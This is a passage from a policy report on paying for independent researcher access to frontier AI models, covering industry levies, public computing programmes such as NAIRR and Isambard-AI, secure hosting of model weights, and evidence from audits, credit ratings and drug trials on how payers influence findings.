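A deep-access project might cost about $1 million, made up of $208,000 for the interpretability study priced earlier and $400,000 each for two people for a year. At that price, $360 million would pay for about 360 projects a year. If each project used one copy of a trillion-parameter model for three months, an average of 90 copies would be running at any time, close to the 100 research copies considered earlier.

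This estimate is too high for the proposal as written. The forecasts include Amazon's warehouses and data centres for ordinary cloud customers, while Koivula and Tlaie wanted to count only spending on general-purpose AI development. If half the total qualified and a tenth of the income went to administration, the fund would have $162 million, enough for about 160 projects. University researchers would cost less than the assumed $400,000 each. At $150,000 each, including overheads, the same money would pay for about 320 projects and 640 researchers. There may not yet be that many qualified people outside the companies, so a fund might do better to spend part of its income on training in its first years.

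OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the table, although many researchers would want to study their models. The listed companies supply much of the computing that other developers rent. A levy that exempted the developers who rent might still raise enough money, but it would charge Meta for research that mostly concerned its competitors.

The base also changes for reasons unrelated to research. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in supplying capacity. Under this formula, that cut would reduce the fund by $2.5 million.

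### What older levies have achieved

Governments have charged industries for oversight and research for decades, and four of these schemes are especially relevant.

| Levy | Base and rate | Amount raised | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug user fees | About $4.7 million per full application in fiscal 2026, plus yearly fees on approved products | Roughly $1.5 billion a year | Government review of new drugs |
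| US accounting support fee | A fixed budget, divided mainly by companies' market value | About $375 million in 2025 | The regulator that oversees auditors |
| UK gambling levy | 0.1% to 1.1% of what operators keep after paying winnings | An expected £90–100 million a year | Treatment (50%), prevention (30%) and research (20%) |
| Italian drug-promotion charge | 5% of spending on promoting drugs to doctors | About €80 million for research in the first three funding rounds | Independent drug studies, and treatments for rare diseases |

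US drug user fees show that a levy can make an agency work faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. Congress also set a minimum for its own funding of drug reviews, so that the fees added to public money instead of replacing it. An AI levy would need a similar rule to stop a government from cutting its existing research grants by the amount the levy raised.

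The problems with the drug fees come largely from their terms. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the FDA has negotiated goals with the industry, and many of those goals are deadlines. Researchers later found more safety problems among drugs that the agency had approved just before a deadline than among other drugs. For the first ten years, the agency also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI fund restricted to tests before release similarly couldn't pay for research on models after release.

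The accounting support fee pays for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the board as a non-profit corporation whose budget needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The fee is simple to collect because an auditor normally can't approve the accounts of a company that is behind on its fee.

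Kalkar and colleagues use both American schemes as models for funding AI evaluators, but neither pays for an outside examination of the product. A listed company chooses and pays its own auditor, and a drug company runs its own trials. An AI levy that closely copied these schemes would therefore pay a regulator to check tests that developers had commissioned, which would be useful but wouldn't give independent researchers anything.

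Britain's gambling levy pays for research. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to create it, but for nearly twenty years they relied on donations from operators, some of which gave only token amounts. The levy took effect in April 2025. A public funding agency awards the share meant for research, so operators can't choose the projects. An AI company with $25 billion in revenue would pay $275 million a year at the top gambling rate, but $12.5 million at the proposed AI rate of 0.05%.

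The gambling levy has two weaknesses: its research budget depends on gamblers continuing to lose money, and research gets only a fifth of the proceeds. A new AI levy would probably face similar competition from other good causes. The £18–20 million a year that goes to gambling research would pay for only about 25 AI projects at $1 million each.

Italy's charge on drug companies is the closest precedent for a levy that funds independent research on the payers' own products. Since 2003, the companies have owed 5% of what they spend promoting their drugs to doctors, excluding sales staff salaries. Half the money goes to research, including trials that compare existing drugs and have little commercial appeal. The Italian Medicines Agency supported about 150 studies in its first three funding rounds, from 2005 to 2007, at an average of just over €500,000 each.

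But the charge depends on companies' own declarations of what counts as promotion, and the funding rounds became irregular after 2009. A research group can't keep its staff through a gap of several years. An AI fund would need to publish a schedule of grants and hold enough in reserve to meet it, even if the companies' payments arrived every year.

### Competition and growth

A levy with a high fixed charge could harm competition. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a per-model fee as high as the FDA's $4.7 million application fee would take almost 1% of revenue. At a rate of 0.05% of revenue, the same company would pay $250,000, less than the cost of one employee on the access team in the earlier example. Charging a percentage of revenue and exempting smaller companies would avoid most of this problem.

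Foreign competition is a harder problem. A law can charge foreign developers on sales to local customers, as New York's does with those that operate in the state and are large enough. It can't easily charge a foreign company that has published its model's weights and sells nothing locally. American businesses could run that model without contributing to the fund, although researchers could study it without the developer's help.

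Economists also worry about discouraging investment. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, stresses the difference between taxing final AI services and taxing productive capital, which favours basing a levy on revenue from consumers rather than on capital spending. The Tax Policy Center argues that an AI tax can't both slow the technology much and raise a lot of money. This is a much stronger objection to taxes meant to slow AI down than to a research levy, which only has to raise money and can do so at a low rate.

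The fund's dependence on the industry's growth would be a more serious problem. If the four companies in the table halved their spending, the fund's income would fall from about $365 million to $183 million. Researchers might therefore hesitate to support limits on AI development, since they could lose their jobs if a limit worked. A fixed budget would remove most of this dependence, because companies would pay a higher percentage if the industry shrank. The law could also base each year's charge on a three-year average of spending, which would give the fund time to adjust but would still leave it dependent on growth.

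### Keeping the money for research

Once a levy exists, other groups will want the money. Most recent American proposals to tax AI would not fund research on models. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that revenue from Representative Casar's token tax would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. If AI does cause mass unemployment, these claims on the money will be hard to resist.

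Faivre and Cen offer the best argument for setting some of the revenue aside. They give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share its gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. Paying for oversight takes far less money than sharing the gains and costs. A government that raised $10 billion from AI companies could put $200 million into deep-access research and have 98% left for other uses.

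A statute meant to fund independent research would have to name it as a use of the levy, set a minimum share for it and specify whether unspent money carries over. Reserving money for "AI safety" or "oversight" wouldn't be enough. The EU's fee, for example, is legally tied to supervising platforms, and the Commission properly spends almost all of it on staff, IT and outside contracts. The statute should also let the fund pay for security and for hosting retired models, which an ordinary research grant might exclude. A separate body could then choose the projects.

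A fairly short amendment would let New York fund researcher access through a levy. The state already has a list of payers, a collector and a penalty for not paying. The legislature would have to add research to the permitted uses of the money, since the department can't widen them by regulation. It would also have to create a right of access to the models.

### Paying for access that a developer refuses

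A fund with $360 million can rent thousands of GPUs but can't run a closed model on them without the weights. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but their funding formula can't provide it. Unless developers are also required to give access, the grants would probably go to research on open-weight models and to black-box studies. Developers might point to their payments as evidence that they had done their part.

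A levy could make an access duty easier to comply with. Suppose a developer with $25 billion in annual revenue pays a levy of 0.05%, or $12.5 million a year. If the fund paid the developer the rental price to host 20 copies of a trillion-parameter model, the developer would get back about $9.5 million. A developer that delayed every request would pay the same levy and earn nothing from hosting. The payments would have to follow a published price index and exclude compensation for lost sales.

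Even this incentive might be too weak, because $9.5 million is only 0.04% of revenue for a company of that size, and one damaging study could cost it far more in lost customers.

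## Can public computing infrastructure carry the cost?

The United States has tested public computing for AI research since January 2024 through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation. Hundreds of research teams have used it, including many that couldn't have paid for the computing themselves. But a public computer can't run a closed model unless the developer provides the weights, and a grant funded by a levy has the same limitation.

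### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million office

In early 2023, the task force that Congress ordered to design the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That is about $433 million a year. Congress never provided money on that scale, so the National Science Foundation began with a pilot in which agencies and companies contributed computing, data and software.

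The pilot grew quickly. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, and counts over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months. A year later the total was about 900, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre, with help from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single portal for applicants, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. The award doesn't allow it to buy or operate the computers that researchers use. The NSF will review its work after two years, and continued funding depends on the money being available.

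The award averages $7 million a year, less than 2% of what the task force wanted, though the comparison is a little unfair because the task force's plan also paid for machines. The headline of Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) overstates the award, because the NSF has funded an office that looks permanent while the computing still depends on other budgets and on donors.

Congress apparently hadn't passed a permanent statute by December 2026. A Senate bill, S. 4441, would establish NAIRR within the NSF (Congress Docket). A bipartisan House proposal from June would write existing AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

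The budget is also unsettled. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would provide $655 million for AI of every kind, down from $965 million in fiscal 2025. NSF promises in the request to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but the task force's version would use two-thirds of the $655 million. Congress may well provide more than the request. For fiscal 2026, the president proposed $3.9 billion for the whole NSF and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

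The office that runs NAIRR also funds other programmes. NSF (2026) slides show that the office awarded $249 million across all its programmes in fiscal 2025, well below the roughly $433 million a year that the task force wanted for NAIRR alone. The NSF has announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs, which should add some capacity.

### What taxpayers buy and what companies donate

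A researcher applies through the NAIRR portal by submitting a short proposal and naming the machines or services she needs. Granted describes a monthly cycle for awarding allocations, which is much faster than most grant competitions. If she succeeds, she gets computing time or credits but no cash, so someone else still has to pay her salary.

Some of the machines are university supercomputers that the NSF had already funded. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2 among them. The Department of Energy contributes time on its supercomputers. Companies provide much of the newest hardware and all the access to closed models.

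| Resource | Who pays | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| University and national-laboratory supercomputers | Taxpayers | Run, alter and retrain any open-weight model that fits |
| Nvidia's cloud servers | Nvidia | The same, on newer machines |
| Voltage Park's cloud servers | Voltage Park | The same, within a total gift of one million H100 GPU-hours |
| Credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | The developers | Send prompts and read the outputs |
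| Operations centre | Taxpayers | Get training, support and help with applications |

The company gifts are useful but not enormous. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours would cost $3.4 million at the August rental price and could host seven copies of the earlier example's trillion-parameter model for a year. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* describes Nvidia's allocations as at least four servers for at least a month, with technical support. Four servers contain 32 GPUs, as many as the earlier example's adapter study needed for fine-tuning. A university group with an open-weight model could therefore do that study without paying for computing.

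The same group would get much less from a closed model. At the start of the pilot, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. The full amount would pay for about 66 black-box lying studies at $15,000 each, but it would not give researchers access to a model's activations. Anthropic offered Claude access to ten researchers working on climate change, who were using the model as a tool rather than studying it. Neither company was obliged to provide more when its gift ran out.

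NAIRR's stated goals include advancing AI interpretability, and its public computers are well suited to that work as long as the model's weights are public. NAIRR gives researchers roughly the same access to closed models as they could get through the companies' own credit programmes.

Capacity is also limited. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts NAIRR's computing power at 3.77 exaFLOPS, about as much as 5,000 H100s. If all of it were available as H100s, it could host 312 copies of the trillion-parameter model, with no capacity left for other work. The 100 research copies considered earlier would take up almost a third, leaving less for researchers in medicine, agriculture and every other field that NAIRR serves.

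### GovAI's proposal for closed models

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, saw this problem before NAIRR existed. Their 2022 blog post, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models behind APIs. Academics given only computers and data would then be unable to study the most important systems.

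Their solution was a national research API that would give researchers access both to models hosted by NAIRR and to models that stayed on the developers' machines. The API would support prompting, fine-tuning and interpretability work. Researchers could use their NAIRR computing budgets for either kind of model, so a biologist might train a small model with her allocation while a safety researcher used hers to query a company's large one.

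Anderljung and colleagues thought researcher access would be cheap. They estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $24, based on 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of around 20 tokens each, at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. They rounded this up to $100. Giving five times that amount, or $500, to each of the roughly 19,000 American doctoral students in AI would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large language model at the time.

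That estimate still works for short black-box studies such as the bias study, which would cost $4 at the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier. But it doesn't work for deep access, since the $208,000 interpretability study would use up the allowances of 416 students. A national API would therefore need separate budgets for the two kinds of work, or a few interpretability projects could consume most of the money.

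Anderljung and colleagues expected persuading companies to take part to be the hardest step. They suggested that a developer might join to build public trust or to have outsiders find its mistakes, and that NAIRR could pay it for access. They also thought the government could require access to its own high-stakes models, but they didn't propose forcing private developers to join. Four years later, developers give credits to NAIRR, but the deep access that OpenAI and Anthropic have granted came through private agreements with a few evaluators.

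A legal duty would fill this gap in the proposal and make its two arrangements very different. If the model stays with the developer, NAIRR only pays the bill, and the developer keeps control of the machines. Moving the model to a public machine would take most of that control away from the developer, but the government would then have to protect a model that criminals and foreign states would want to steal.

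GovAI's version would also involve monitoring. Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to watch for suspicious use and restrict queries of dangerous models. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), submitted to the task force, also recommended extra review for projects that use large amounts of compute. A public host could at least keep its logs from the developer, and the law should require this.

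### Keeping frontier weights on a public machine

Academic supercomputers are a poor place to keep valuable model weights because thousands of people from many institutions log in and run their own programs. In May 2020, attackers used stolen university logins to break into several European supercomputers, including Britain's ARCHER in Edinburgh, which had to shut down. NAIRR has a separate "secure" branch, but the agencies created it for sensitive data such as medical records. Frontier weights need the same protection from leaks and careless users, but they may also attract a well-funded intelligence service.

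A safer design would put the models on separate machines with their own network, guarded premises and a small vetted staff. It could also use confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects a program even from the people who run the computer. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the public facility.
2. The facility's chips produce a signed report of exactly which software they are running.
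3. The developer's server checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the software matches the version both sides approved.
4. The chips decrypt the weights inside protected memory, where the facility's administrators can't read them.
5. Researchers send experiments to the model through an interface that limits what can leave.

Much of NAIRR's older hardware couldn't be used, because the H100 was Nvidia's first GPU to support this feature. In the third step, a developer that holds the only key can also end a study it dislikes by refusing to release the key after the next restart. The law could require the developer to leave a copy of the key with an independent custodian bound by published rules.

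The limit on outgoing data has to be set carefully too, because a limit that protects the weights can also keep large research tools inside the facility. If each research group could take out 100 megabytes a day, a thief using one group's account would need 27 years to copy 1,000 GB of weights directly, although reconstructing them approximately from activations might take less. A lie-detecting probe with 16,000 numbers would fit easily within a day's limit. But the sparse autoencoder from the earlier example, with a million features, would be about 64 GB and take 640 days to export. The researcher could publish her results, but other scientists would need an account at the facility to check the autoencoder that produced them.

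Developers would have practical objections as well. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Moving a model to a public machine could require months of engineering and reveal trade secrets about how the company runs it efficiently. The facility would have to repeat some of this work for each new model, and might receive the model long after researchers most wanted to test it.

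Someone also has to bear the loss if the weights leak. A developer could reasonably demand compensation from the government, but American agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation without permission from Congress. The statute would need to cap the amount, set up an insurance scheme or make developers bear the risk themselves.

The machines would be the easier part to pay for. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and building, lasts five years and costs $0.60 an hour to run. The 1,600 GPUs needed for 100 model copies would then cost $21 million a year. Twenty guards and security engineers at $400,000 each would bring the total to $29 million, or about 4% of the NSF's 2027 request for AI. A facility with ten copies might be a sensible start, although it would need nearly as many security staff.

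### The Deep Inference Fabric, Britain and California

The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University in Boston, has already built much of the interface such a facility would need. The NSF gave it $9 million to let researchers study the internals of large open-weight models remotely. The Fabric uses DeltaAI, a newer cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

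A researcher writes a short program on her laptop with the project's free software, NNsight. For the lying study, the program might run the model on a question, record the activations *a* at layer 40, replace them with *a + cw* and let the model continue to the answer. Her laptop sends the program to the server, which runs it on an already loaded copy of the model. The server returns only the values she asked to save, so she doesn't have to download the model or reserve enough GPUs to hold it.

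If 50 researchers share the 16 H100s that host a trillion-parameter model, hosting costs each of them about $790 a month instead of $39,500. They have to wait for each other at busy times, and sharing doesn't work well for full fine-tuning because each researcher would end up with a different model. But for reading and changing activations, sharing is probably the best value of any public design.

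A closed model could run behind the same kind of interface, on the developer's machines or secure public ones. The developer would need stronger protection than Northeastern, which hosts weights anyone can download and so has no reason to stop users from reconstructing them. Still, a university already provides remote white-box access for research, so a developer can't plausibly argue that it is technically impossible.

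Britain has concentrated on hardware. Its AI Research Resource combines Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, with the smaller Dawn system in Cambridge. Each GH200 contains a GPU similar to an H100, so Isambard-AI alone has about as much computing power as Nagar and Eaves estimated for the whole of NAIRR. Comparing chips is more reliable than comparing published speeds, because the 21 exaFLOPS that the British government advertises for Isambard-AI is based on less precise calculations than NAIRR's 3.77 exaFLOPS.

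The UK government opened Isambard-AI fully in July 2025 and plans to expand the AI Research Resource, which includes it, twentyfold by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute also uses the resource's machines. This computing capacity doesn't give academics access to closed models, and even the institute relies on agreements with developers to test theirs. British researchers therefore have plenty of public computing for work on open-weight models, but no stronger claim than American researchers to access closed ones.

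California has barely begun work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups included in SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. Nagar and Eaves noted in August 2025 that the bill gave no specifics and only set up a commission to study the idea. The final law calls for a report by 1 January 2027, and even that work depends on funding from the legislature.

| Design | Capacity | Public budget | Status | Deep access to closed models |
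|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 5,000 H100s in 2025 | $35 million over five years for operations; machines paid for separately | Moving out of its pilot | None |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Part of the DeltaAI cluster | $9 million | Operating | None |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 GH200s, plus Dawn | £225 million for Isambard-AI | Operating; expansion planned | None |
| CalCompute | None yet | No fixed sum in the law | Planning stage | Not in the law |

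Unlike the others, California's cluster hasn't been built yet, so its planners could include a secure section for closed models from the start. That would be easier than adding one to a shared supercomputer later. The legislature would also have to require developers to supply model weights, which SB 53 doesn't do.

### Should taxpayers pay?

Nagar and Eaves argue for public computing on the grounds that scientific knowledge is a public good. Nobody can easily stop others from using it, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A university that discovers how to detect lying in AI models can't collect a fee from every company and customer that benefits, so it will spend less on the research than society would want. This is why governments already pay for much of science.

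The public-good argument applies better to research findings than to computing because, as Heim and Anderljung point out, compute is finite and one project's use of it leaves less for others. The argument also doesn't establish which members of the public should pay. A levy on AI companies can fund a public good just as well as income tax can, and would put more of the cost on those who profit from the models.

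Independence is a stronger reason for public machines. A researcher who works on Isambard-AI or Delta can run experiments without a developer's permission, and a company can't withdraw the machine after a critical paper. Donated resources are less secure. If Nvidia or OpenAI left NAIRR, the public supercomputers would remain, but the program could lose some of its best hardware and all of that company's credits. A government could base its core service on machines it owns and treat donations as extras.

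Owning them may also save money:

cost per hour used = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + running cost per hour) ÷ share of hours in use

The $40,000 GPU above costs $1.68 per hour of use if it is busy 90% of the time, half the August rental price of $3.38. At 40% use, the cost rises to $3.78 and renting is cheaper. The break-even point is about 45%. Russell Wald, Stanford HAI's policy director, estimated that subsidised cloud credits cost seven times as much as federal machines, if the machines run continuously. The assumed GPU would save that much compared with Amazon's price of $12.29 an hour, but not compared with the cheaper providers in the August index. A government should therefore own enough GPUs for steady demand and rent more for busy periods.

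Ownership, however, leaves researchers with ageing machines. Frontera opened in 2019 and Bridges-2 in 2021. Most of Delta's A100 GPUs have 40 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need at least 28 of them instead of 16 H100s, and would run much more slowly. The NSF has requested $81 million for 2027 to continue building a larger facility in Texas, which will also age. A public programme for frontier models would have to replace part of its hardware every two or three years, and the shorter hardware lifetime in the formula would raise the cost of each hour.

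Yearly budgets make such planning difficult. In 2024 Britain's new government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AI Research Resource, then announced the twentyfold expansion the following January. In July 2026, Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's top science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027, despite the pledge. A researcher who needs the same model for a four-year doctorate can't rely on a machine funded for one year. The EU has handled this better with EuroHPC, its shared supercomputing programme, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and doesn't charge researchers.

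The fairness objection is hardest to answer when public money goes directly to developers. If NAIRR bought hosting for 100 copies of closed models at the rental price, taxpayers would pay some of the world's fastest-growing companies about $47 million a year so that researchers could check those companies' products. The ordinary API price could also include a profit. The objection is weaker for a public machine with no ties to the developers, since researchers can use it for open-weight models and for other sciences.

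Public money can also buy models made for study. The NSF has put $75 million and Nvidia $77 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. Researchers can examine these models as deeply as they like without anyone paying or compelling a company to grant access. For studying how language models work in general, building open models may be a better use of money than buying access to a closed one. But research on these models can't show whether a particular company's product deceives its customers.

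Taxpayers also don't have to pay for everything that runs on a public machine. The state could own the secure facility and choose its operator, while the developers whose models are held there pay the yearly bill. For the $29 million facility, five large developers would each owe $5.8 million a year, or 0.02% of $25 billion in annual revenue. The law would need to set those payments in advance and require that they go through the treasury or a separate fund, so that a developer couldn't threaten the facility's budget during a dispute.

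## Does the payer influence the findings, and can payment be separated from control?

The payer can influence the findings, and the best evidence comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers changed who chose, paid and checked environmental auditors, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Taking the choice of examiner away from the company therefore seems worthwhile. But evidence from other fields suggests a company can still shape the results if it controls what the examiner sees.

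### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The state regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, each team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

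Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, nearly twice what the other plants reported paying. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

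Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit on airborne particles, but back-checks by engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Some auditors probably never took the measurements, since plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to carry out at a textile factory.

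Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't just due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Plants more than ten times over the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection from utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for those just over it.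 Honest AI audits might likewise change little unless someone acts on the findings.

### Why the trial can't isolate payment

The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the changes probably depended on each other. Suppose an auditor who softens a report gains *b*, in bribes or future business. If *p* is the chance that someone checks the report and *L* is what the auditor loses if caught, softening the report pays when:

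*b* > *pL*

Random assignment and a flat fee reduce *b*. Back-checks raise *p*, and good pay raises *L* because an auditor has more to lose.

A hypothetical AI evaluator could gain $2 million in future contracts from a lenient report but would lose $8 million if caught. With a 20% chance of a check, the expected loss is $1.6 million, so leniency would still be profitable. If random assignment cut the gain to $1 million, leniency would no longer be profitable. But with no checks, the expected loss is zero, and even a small favour would be worth accepting. A law that moved payment into a pooled fund without paying for checks could therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat reform did.

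When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the previous trend. This suggests that the bonuses themselves helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase.

The trial also didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A levy would take money from the companies under examination. But if neither the levy nor the auditor's fee depended on the findings, the auditor would have little more reason to please the company than the auditors in Gujarat had.

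The bigger difference is that a pollution reading has a right answer, which an engineer with the same equipment can check days later. Two competent teams testing an AI model for deception can disagree because they used different prompts, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

Surprise checks would also be harder. Gujarat's engineers could turn up at the factory, but a second evaluator who needs a model's activations must ask the developer for access. For black-box tests, the second evaluator could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the first evaluator's prompts. That would at least show whether the developer had given the first evaluator the same model it sells.

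### Credit ratings

Credit ratings provide better evidence on the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies started charging the borrowers, known as issuers.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings first, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to the same level, mainly for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so the new source of payment is the most likely explanation.

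Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies with similar findings. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

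These incentives contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that couldn't get the top AAA rating for a mortgage security from one agency could try another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also contributed, because they badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling nationwide.

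AI developers currently have less to gain from a good report than those banks did, because they can sell a model without one. That would change if a law or an insurer made a favourable evaluation a condition of release. But evaluators have very few potential clients. A firm that works for four developers might lose a quarter of its income if one left, so it could be more tempted to soften a report than an agency with thousands of issuers was.

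A client can also influence an examiner through other business. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice to companies they assess. But that rule might not cover Accenture's work helping its own clients adopt Claude.

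### Industry-sponsored drug trials

In drug research, a sponsor can get favourable results without anyone falsifying data. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined earlier papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results, so if half of the other studies did, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

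The sponsored studies were at least as careful by the standard measures, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. Companies mostly pay to test drugs they already expect to work, which could explain part of the gap. But sponsors can also compare their drug with a weak one, give the competing drug at an unsuitable dose, or publish only the outcomes that look good.

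Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly, most of them funded by a manufacturer. Of the sponsored trials, 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials funded by different companies contradicted each other about which drug was better, so they can't all have favoured the better one. This pattern is hard to explain unless funding influenced the findings.

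AI evaluations leave at least as much room for choices like these. For example, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did much worse on new kinds of lies than on familiar ones. A developer advertising such a detector could pay for an honest test that used only the familiar kinds. An evaluator can also make a model look less dangerous by giving it poor tools or spending little time on prompts. But the direction of the bias is harder to predict than in medicine, because some developers may welcome a report that their model is exceptionally capable.

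Medicine's main defence is to make researchers register their plans before a trial begins. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Before testing, an evaluator would record the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed, and would later have to justify any changes. The final report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones. An evaluator could still choose an easy question, so someone other than the developer also has to approve the plan.

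### Unpaid academics at Meta

Refusing a company's money doesn't remove its influence if the company controls the data. In 2020, Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the American presidential election. Meta covered the research costs but didn't pay the academics or their universities. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its own staff handled the raw data.

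In one experiment, the team replaced Facebook's usual feed with posts in chronological order for about three months. More than 23,000 users took part, and the change had no detectable effect on their political polarisation. But Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later reported that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes around the election, some of them to its ordinary feed. They estimated that these changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an ordinary feed that showed less misinformation than usual. Its result may be correct for those months and still be weak evidence about Facebook at other times.

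Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project had invited as an independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he argued in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the project wasn't a model for future work with companies, because Meta had decided whether it would happen and Meta's staff knew far more about the data than the academics did.

This case is the closest to research on frontier models. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI either, but they work on its machines and depend on it for access. If OpenAI changed a model's safeguards halfway through a study, the two groups could have the same problem as the academics at Meta. A contract or law could require the developer to keep the tested version unchanged and give researchers a dated record of every change to the surrounding system.

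Developers can also influence evaluators they don't pay. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access to future models depends on good relations with developers, which may discourage evaluators from publishing damaging findings. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know this pressure first-hand. In the formula, future access is part of *b* even when the evaluator is unpaid.

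### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

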